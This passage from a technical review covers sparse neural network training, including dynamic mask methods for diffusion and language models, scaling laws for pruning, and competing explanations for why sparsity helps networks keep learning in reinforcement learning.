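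The gain on QuickDraw is too large to explain this way. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that the model had more weights than it needed for this dataset, since it could match the dense model even at 90% sparsity. When they repeated the test with a smaller model, quality tended to fall as sparsity rose. Latent Diffusion couldn't produce good images of faces at 90% sparsity with any of the three methods.

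The dynamic methods at first replaced half of the connections at each mask update, and above 50% sparsity they often did worse than static masks. Replacing only 5% usually improved their results at high sparsity, and with Latent Diffusion they then beat static masks. Oliveira and colleagues trained with a variant of Adam, which may have made large replacements especially harmful by taking oversized first steps on new connections.

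The savings in computation were modest where quality held up. Removing 25% of Latent Diffusion's weights would cut its computation by only 9%, because the ERK rule removes a smaller share of connections from small layers, which can still need a lot of computation.

### Pretraining language models

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Xiao and colleagues saw error jump after mask updates, and the jumps were larger in larger models and when a larger share of connections was replaced at once. Unless Adam's oversized first steps were corrected, SET and RigL did worse than a fixed random mask at every sparsity from 50% to 90%.

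The full remedy, called SMET, combines the step counters and warm-up described earlier with a higher learning rate. It multiplies the rate by $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the share of connections present, so at 90% sparsity the rate is about 3.2 times as high. These are the resulting perplexities:

| Weights in the dense model | Dense | SMET |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.06 | 33.38 |
| 130 million | 25.08 | 25.21 |
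| 350 million | 18.80 | 18.90 |
| 1 billion | 15.56 | 15.61 |

At a billion weights, SMET had a prediction error of 2.748, compared with 2.745 for the dense model. It almost matched dense training while using less memory. However, the published comparison doesn't include the sparsity of the SMET models, and the dense results come from an earlier paper by another team.

Xiao and colleagues also found that larger models lost less from sparsity, but they trained models of different sizes on the same 5.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That gave the 130-million-weight model 40 tokens per weight and the largest model about 5. A model with so little data per weight may not yet need all its weights, so the gap between sparse and dense models could widen with longer training.

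### Growing connections from the shape of the network

Cannistraci-Hebb training chooses new connections using ideas from network science, rather than gradients or pure chance. Researchers in that field predict missing links, such as unknown interactions between proteins, from the links they already know. *Cannistraci-Hebb Training on Ultra-Sparse Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes the underlying theory as using only the network's topology, meaning its pattern of connections. The idea is that neurons in a tightly connected group tend to be active together, so a new connection within the group is likely to be useful.

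To score a missing connection between neurons $u$ and $v$, the method looks at existing paths of three connections between them. In the version designed for large models,

$$\text{score}(u,v) = \sum_z \frac{1 + i_z}{1 + e_z}$$

where $z$ runs over the neurons in the middle of those paths, $i_z$ counts the links from $z$ to others in this group, and $e_z$ counts its links to neurons outside. If one middle neuron has three links inside and one outside, and another has one inside and three outside, they contribute 2 and 0.5, for a score of 2.5.

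The original method always grew the connections with the highest scores, so it soon began removing and regrowing the same ones instead of trying new ones. A newer version, CHTs, picks connections at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. In a short test on a small language model, this worked better than purely random growth or always choosing the highest scores.

*Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* compared several methods on language models at 70% sparsity. CHTss is a variant of CHTs that starts at 50% sparsity and gradually removes more connections. The figures are perplexities:

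| Method | 60 million weights | 130 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26.56 | 19.27 | 14.62 |
| SET | 31.77 | 20.82 | 16.37 |
| RigL | 39.96 | 25.85 | 149.17 |
| GMP | 29.22 | 20.49 | 31.76 |
| CHTs | 28.12 | 20.10 | 14.53 |
| CHTss | 27.62 | 19.85 | 15.41 |

CHTs beat the dense model at the largest size, but by only 0.09, with no measure of variation between runs. Some other results look erratic. For example, at 60 million weights, SET did better at 80% sparsity (30.69) than at 70%. Both new methods did worse than dense training at the two smaller sizes, and the gap widened as sparsity increased. At 95% sparsity, the 130-million-weight CHTs model had a perplexity of 26.45.

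The study attributes RigL's failure to unreliable gradients caused by bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Low precision probably isn't the whole explanation. RigL did improve with higher precision, but Xiao and colleagues also used bfloat16, and their RigL models finished only about one or two points behind SET.

CHTs also differs from SET in its starting mask and in how it removes connections, so its lead over SET can't all be due to the new growth rule. SET also ran without a correction for Adam's oversized steps in this comparison. Nobody seems to have compared CHTs directly with SMET.

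### Sparse and dense models at equal compute

A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) added sparsity to such a law as a separate quantity. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin and colleagues found that a standard law works for gradual pruning without an extra term if one uses the average number of weights during training:

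$$L = \frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $\bar N$ is that average, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Across 30 combinations of size, sparsity and training length, the law's predictions were off by 0.016 on average. The errors were largest at 60% sparsity, where they averaged 0.03.

For example, a model with 138 million prunable weights, trained with their schedule to a final sparsity of 80%, has about 55 million of these weights on average during training and 28 million at the end. The law predicts that it will do as well as a dense model with 55 million weights throughout. Training either model would take the same computation on ideal hardware, but the pruned one ends up half the size. Gradual pruning therefore yields a model that takes fewer resources to run, though not one that performs better for a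 given amount of training computation.

Even that saving depends on hardware that can skip the missing weights. Jin and colleagues used masks, so their runs at 80% sparsity could take up to five times as much computation as they estimated.

By this law, a model that is sparse throughout training should do worse than a dense model with the same layer sizes, because its average number of weights is lower. The near-dense results for SMET and CHTs seem to conflict with that. One possible reason is that Jin and colleagues tested only pruning and did not move connections. Another is training length, since Jin and colleagues used at least 205 tokens per prunable weight, while Xiao and colleagues used about 13 per weight in their largest model.

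### Small changes in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this changes only 5% to 30% of the weights, even though the training procedure doesn't explicitly limit how many can change. The changed weights are spread over nearly all the model's matrices, and the sets of weights changed in repeated runs overlap more than expected by chance.

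This is an observation about ordinary dense training. The unchanged weights remain in the network and contribute to every output, so only the change is sparse. The percentage also depends on how one measures it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirmed at bfloat16 precision that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised training, but found that the share grows as training continues. Rounding may hide some changes. Near a value of 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so a weight that has moved by 0.003 can look unchanged.

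Other researchers have applied this observation by choosing in advance which weights to train. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) trained a random 1% or less of the weights and matched or exceeded the results of training them all. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared several ways of choosing the weights. Training only those most important to each matrix's strongest directions worked worst. Training the remaining weights together with small ones, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced ordinary training.

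These methods save memory during training, but they freeze weights instead of removing them. The second result is a reason to be cautious about pruning before reinforcement learning, because GMP and SET remove small weights first. Xiao and colleagues leave the use of SMET in reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work.

### No tests of plasticity

None of these studies reports a test of plasticity. They measure how well a model generates images or predicts text, not how well it can learn something new afterwards. *Brain network science modelling* uses the word "plasticity", but to mean changes in the pattern of connections, as when a brain forms and loses synapses.

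GANs would be a natural place for such a test, because the discriminator's training data change whenever the generator improves. The balance ratio can't replace the test, because a low ratio could mean either that the generator has lost its ability to learn or that the discriminator is ahead.

Cannistraci-Hebb training would also be worth testing, because it deliberately removes neurons that have lost their connections. In a CIFAR-10 classifier at 99% sparsity, CHTs kept 54% of the neurons, compared with 59% for RigL and 100% for SET. It still had the highest accuracy, at 69.97%, compared with 63.90% for RigL and 62.70% for SET. Losing almost half its neurons evidently did no harm on fixed data, but it might leave the network with fewer neurons for learning when the task changes.

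## Why sparsity might preserve the ability to learn

Sparse networks that keep learning tend to have smaller weights, fewer dormant neurons, a higher effective rank and less correlated gradients than dense ones. Any of these differences could be the reason they keep learning, or only a side effect.

Lyle and colleagues tested some of these candidates in dense networks. They trained 128 DQN agents on simple tasks built from image collections and found that no measurement correlated with plasticity in the same direction on every task. Larger weights were associated with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 images but slightly less on MNIST digits. For effective rank and inactive neurons, the direction depended on how the task gave rewards. Dead neurons can still stop a particular network from learning, but none of these measurements explains plasticity loss in general.

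GMP and static sparse training may also need different explanations, because GMP starts with a dense network.

### Smaller weights and larger steps

Klein and colleagues list four ways that growing weights could harm plasticity: sharper curvature, saturated neurons, gradients that point along the same line, and a change in the effective learning rate.

*Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* works out the last of these for networks with normalisation layers. Such a layer cancels the overall scale of the weights before it. Multiplying those weights by $c$ leaves the output $f$ unchanged but shrinks the gradient:

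$$f(c\theta) = f(\theta), \qquad \nabla f(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\nabla f(\theta)$$

A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the function as much as a step with learning rate $\eta/\|\theta\|^2$ would if the weights had a norm of 1. The effective learning rate is therefore $\eta/\|\theta\|^2$, which falls to a ninth of its value if the norm triples.

The same paper shows that this can cause plasticity loss. A normalised network was trained to memorise new random labels for CIFAR-10 images 500 times, and its performance fell as its weights grew. Shrinking the weights back to their original norm after each relabelling kept it performing as well as a fresh network.

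If pruning worked this way, it should help normalised networks most. But GMP's largest gains came from Impala networks, which normally have no normalisation layers. Without normalisation, larger weights make the output more sensitive to changes, not less. A high effective learning rate isn't always good either. Holding the rate constant often lowered Rainbow's scores on single Atari games, and gradually reducing it eliminated the drop.

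Pruning may even make the steps smaller. Adam moves every weight by roughly $\eta$, so a layer with $k$ weights and norm $\|w\|$ changes by a relative amount of about

$$\frac{\eta\sqrt{k}}{\|w\|}$$

Suppose the weights follow a bell curve and GMP removes the smallest 95%. Then $\sqrt{k}$ falls to 22% of its old value and the weight norm to 53%, so the relative step falls to 42%. In this respect, pruning resembles lowering the learning rate. This fits the finding by Obando-Ceron and colleagues that a lower learning rate improved wide dense networks, though those networks still didn't match pruned ones.

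Weight decay, which also keeps weights small, didn't match pruning in their experiments at any of the five strengths tested. The similar result from Todorov and colleagues is weaker evidence because their penalty's coefficient was only one millionth.

Small weights can also be a bad sign. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) compared eight training methods on CIFAR-100 with classes added over time. The two methods with the most dormant neurons ended with the smallest weights, because weight decay shrinks the weights of dormant neurons unopposed.

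### Less interference between examples

Another argument is that examples share fewer weights in a sparse network, so learning from one changes the network's outputs for the others less. A small network with three inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output shows when this works. All its hidden-layer weights are 1. Example A has inputs (1, 0, 1) and example B has (0, 1, 1). The output is too low for A and too high for B by the same amount.

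The gradient for the output weights is proportional to the hidden neurons' outputs, with opposite signs for A and B. Here are the results for the dense layer and two masks:

| Hidden-layer connections | Hidden outputs for A | Hidden outputs for B | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | −1 |
| Each neuron has a different input | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 |
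| Every neuron has only the third input | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | −1 |

In the dense layer, any change to the output weights that raises the output for A by 1 also raises it for B by 1, which is the wrong direction for B. Under the first mask, a gradient step that raises A's output by 1 raises B's by only 0.5. The second mask has the same number of connections as the first, but B's output still rises by 1.

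So having fewer weights isn't enough, because a mask deletes the same entries from every example's gradient. Two exactly opposite gradients therefore stay opposite, unless the mask deletes all their entries. The first mask helped because it made the hidden neurons respond differently to A and B.

A random mask needn't do this on average. In *On the Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Randomly Pruned Neural Networks*, Yang and Wang (2022) proved that as layers become infinitely wide, random pruning before training multiplies all the dot products between examples' output gradients by the same constant, which leaves the cosines unchanged.

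The measurements by Ma and colleagues fit this result. Their sparse and dense networks started with similar gradient correlations, and the correlations became much weaker in the sparse networks only during training. If sparsity reduces interference, it must do so mainly by changing how the network develops.

Training itself can create interference. Lyle and colleagues compared gradient descent with a random walk that started from the same weights and took steps of the same length, and conflicting gradients appeared only under gradient descent. Nobody seems to have shown how a random mask would prevent this interference.

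Positively correlated gradients can mean that the network generalises from one example to another, so weak correlation isn't always an advantage. PCGrad tests the effect of gradient conflicts more directly because it removes only those conflicts. It improved the shared trunk's multi-task score but gave no further improvement when combined with GMP. Both methods may have fixed the same conflicts, or GMP may have left little room for improvement.

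### Keeping neurons active

Sparsity could also keep neurons alive by limiting how far one update can move them. A ReLU dies when its total input is negative for every example. If its inputs come from other ReLUs, they are never negative, so an example that calls for a lower output pushes all the incoming weights down together. With $n$ inputs that average $\bar x$, an Adam step lowers the total by about

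$$n\,\eta\,\bar x$$

For 512 inputs averaging 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the drop is 0.051. At 95% sparsity, about 26 inputs remain and the drop is 0.0026. This would explain why sparsity helps most in wide layers and why a lower learning rate helps wide dense networks. The mechanism is plausible, but none of the studies tested it.

There is better evidence that keeping neurons active helps. In the shared trunk, ReDo raised the multi-task score as much as GMP did, even though the effective rank and Fisher trace often stayed close to the dense network's, so reviving neurons was apparently enough to improve the score.

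Robine and colleagues controlled activity directly by measuring each neuron's firing rate (the share of inputs for which its ReLU is on) and adjusting an offset for each neuron to keep the rate within a target range. On two continual learning benchmarks, this matched or beat methods that reset neurons. It also improved a Rainbow agent with layer normalisation, and the improved agent had the best score in four of six Atari games and tied for best in the other two. All these networks were dense, so sparsity isn't the only way to keep neurons active.

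However, a low share of dormant neurons doesn't guarantee good learning. SET reduced dormancy in MOORE but still lowered its score, and layer normalisation left few dormant neurons in agents that did very badly. One reason may be that the measure doesn't count neurons that are always on. A ReLU that fires for every input passes that input through unchanged, so it acts as a linear unit. On Continual ImageNet, ReDo almost eliminated silent neurons, but many others fired for 75% to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies.

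### When a mask changes the dormant share

The dormant shares of sparse and dense networks may not be comparable, even though GMP and SET leave the number of neurons unchanged, because the dormancy score divides each neuron's average output by the average for its layer. Suppose four neurons have average outputs of 40, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 10.75, so the last three score 0.09 and count as dormant at a threshold of 0.1. If pruning halves the first neuron's output, the mean falls to 5.75 and the other three score 0.17. The dormant share drops from 75% to zero, although the outputs of those three neurons haven't changed.

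Another problem is that disconnected neurons can count as active. A neuron with no incoming connections but a positive bias has a constant output, which carries no information about the input, and a neuron with no outgoing connections has no effect on the network's output.

The number of dead neurons measured also depends on the test inputs. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that this number fell as a network learned more CIFAR-100 classes, partly because the test set grew from 5 classes to 100, which made it more likely that some image would activate a given neuron. The paper therefore compares the network with one that started afresh for each task. Sparse and dense agents likewise need to be tested on the same inputs, because a better agent reaches different situations.

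### More independent features

If a network's last hidden layer gives two situations nearly the same features, the output layer can't easily give them different values. A network with a low effective rank may therefore have to rebuild its features before it can learn new targets. Effective rank collapsed under layer normalisation and in MOORE at 99% sparsity, and returns were poor in both cases, which is consistent with this explanation.

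It is less clear that raising an already adequate rank helps, since ReDo improved the shared trunk without raising the rank. Robine and colleagues found that effective rank separated good methods from bad ones on Continual ImageNet but didn't separate the methods at all on CIFAR-100. On Continual ImageNet, the untreated network ended with an effective rank of 92, and the variants with batch normalisation and weight decay ended at 257 to 333.

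*PRIME* (2026) gives an example of a misleadingly high rank. In simulations of drones that provide emergency communications, ordinary multi-agent PPO had a rank of 9 to 10, with 40% to 45% of its neurons dormant. The PRIME method, which periodically resets neurons, had a rank of about 7, with 10% to 18% dormant. The paper suggests that noise from dormant neurons raised PPO's rank without improving its behaviour.

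A mask can raise the rank before any training. In the three-neuron example, the dense layer's outputs for A and B are identical, so their rank is 1, and the first mask raises it to 2. Ma and colleagues' threshold-based rank can also change just because a mask makes the features larger or smaller, although layer normalisation probably limits this.

The multi-task results for SET avoid the first problem. Todorov and colleagues measured rank in the shared convolutional layers, which SET left dense. The mask can't have directly caused the increase in rank there, so SET must have changed what those layers learned.

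### A preference for simple functions

Ma and colleagues also suggest that sparsity biases a network towards simple functions. They measured this with a score for how simple a network's function is when its weights are still random. SimBa's architectural changes had together raised this score from 5.8 to 6.3. Adding a random mask raised it by another 0.3 to 0.4, and returns rose with it.

The score comes from an untrained network, so better play can't have caused the increase. But anything else that changes with sparsity would correlate with returns in the same way. The explanation also doesn't fit GMP, whose networks start dense.

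A network biased toward simple functions should learn natural tasks more easily but arbitrary ones, such as random labels, less easily. If sparse networks are better at learning both, this bias can't be the main reason sparsity helps.

### Flat minima

Todorov and colleagues see the Fisher traces under GMP and SET as a sign that pruning leads networks to flat minima. They argue that flat minima, where small weight changes have little effect on the loss, also make a network less sensitive to changes in the data.

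The difficulty is that flatness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Take a single ReLU with incoming weight $u$, outgoing weight $v$ and an input of 1. For positive $u$, its output is $uv$ and the squared length of the output's gradient is

$$u^2 + v^2$$

With $u = v = 1$, this value is 2. With $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, the network computes the same function, but the value is 100.01. The Fisher trace also uses squared gradients, so a method that changes the balance between layers can alter it without changing the agent's behaviour.

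Flatness can also be a symptom of plasticity loss. If every hidden neuron is dead, changes to almost all the weights have no effect, so the network is very flat and can hardly learn.

Lyle and colleagues' evidence on curvature is more relevant because they measured it for new targets instead of the current task. Gradient descent made the error surface for these targets much sharper in its steepest directions than the random walk did. They also found that changes expected to smooth the error surface, such as layer normalisation, preserved plasticity best. Testing the flat-minima explanation for sparsity would require measuring curvature for new targets in both sparse and dense networks, with their weights on a common scale.

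### Whether sparsity only repairs a bad design

The main rival explanation is that sparsity helps only by correcting a network that is too large or badly designed. Sokar and Castro argue this about agents that learn from images, where the wide layer after flattening causes most of the harm.

In one experiment, they enlarged such a network by adding four residual blocks to the convolutional part, which gave the wide layer more abstract features. They kept the wide layer itself, and performance rose dramatically, so the number of weights alone can't have been the problem. Average pooling also reduced dormancy without any mask. A pruned network may therefore have fewer dormant neurons just because pruning eased the same design fault.

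The best evidence that sparsity does more than compensate for poor design comes from SimBa, which already has layer normalisation and shortcut connections and doesn't flatten images. Ma and colleagues' larger sparse networks outperformed even the dense network of the best size, so sparsity wasn't just offsetting the harm from excessive width. The later study of separate modules also found that large critics benefited from sparsity even with a good design.

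But the rival explanation fits other results from the same research. Well-designed encoders did best when dense, and SimBa networks of the default size gained little from sparsity. A defender of this explanation could also argue that SimBa still has faults that a better design would remove. That argument is hard to refute in general, but if it is right, the advantage of sparsity should shrink as architectures improve.

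Both accounts can be true. A badly designed network may do poorly because its neurons go dormant, in which case sparsity and a better design would both preserve plasticity.

### Experiments that would separate cause from effect

Yuan and colleagues call the accurate measurement of plasticity an open question, but Lyle and colleagues' probe comes close to a direct test. Every 5,000 training steps, they copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on each of ten sets of random targets. They made the targets with another randomly initialised network $g$:

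$$y(x) = a + \sin\big(10^5\, g(x)\big)$$

The factor of $10^5$ makes the targets vary almost at random between inputs. The constant $a$ is the trained network's average prediction, so a fresh network gets no advantage from having outputs near zero. Here too, loss of plasticity showed up mainly as slower learning, so the whole learning curve matters.

The same probe could compare late copies of dense, GMP, SET and static sparse networks. Each should train on the same stored experience and have its own fresh baseline. These invented errors show why:

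| Network | Fresh | Late in training | Plasticity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Sparse, same mask | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The sparse network has lost much less plasticity than the dense one, but it still learns the new targets slightly less well. For GMP, the fresh baseline should also include a dense network, because GMP starts training with one.

Changing the mask late in training, just before the probe, would show when sparsity has its effect. One could mask a dense network, and restore a sparse network's missing connections with weights of zero. If missing connections make learning easier at that point, masking should help the dense network and restoring connections should hurt the sparse one. If sparsity mainly prevents damage earlier in training, masking the dense network should do little good, and the sparse network should keep its advantage after its connections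 return.

One could test a particular cause by changing only that factor in a dense network. For example, one could control the firing rates so that its neurons are as active as the sparse network's, or lower the learning rate to match the sparse network's relative step sizes. Both networks should learn from the same recorded experience, so that playing better can't improve a network's measurements. If the dense network then keeps learning as well as the sparse one, that cause is enough to explain the difference.
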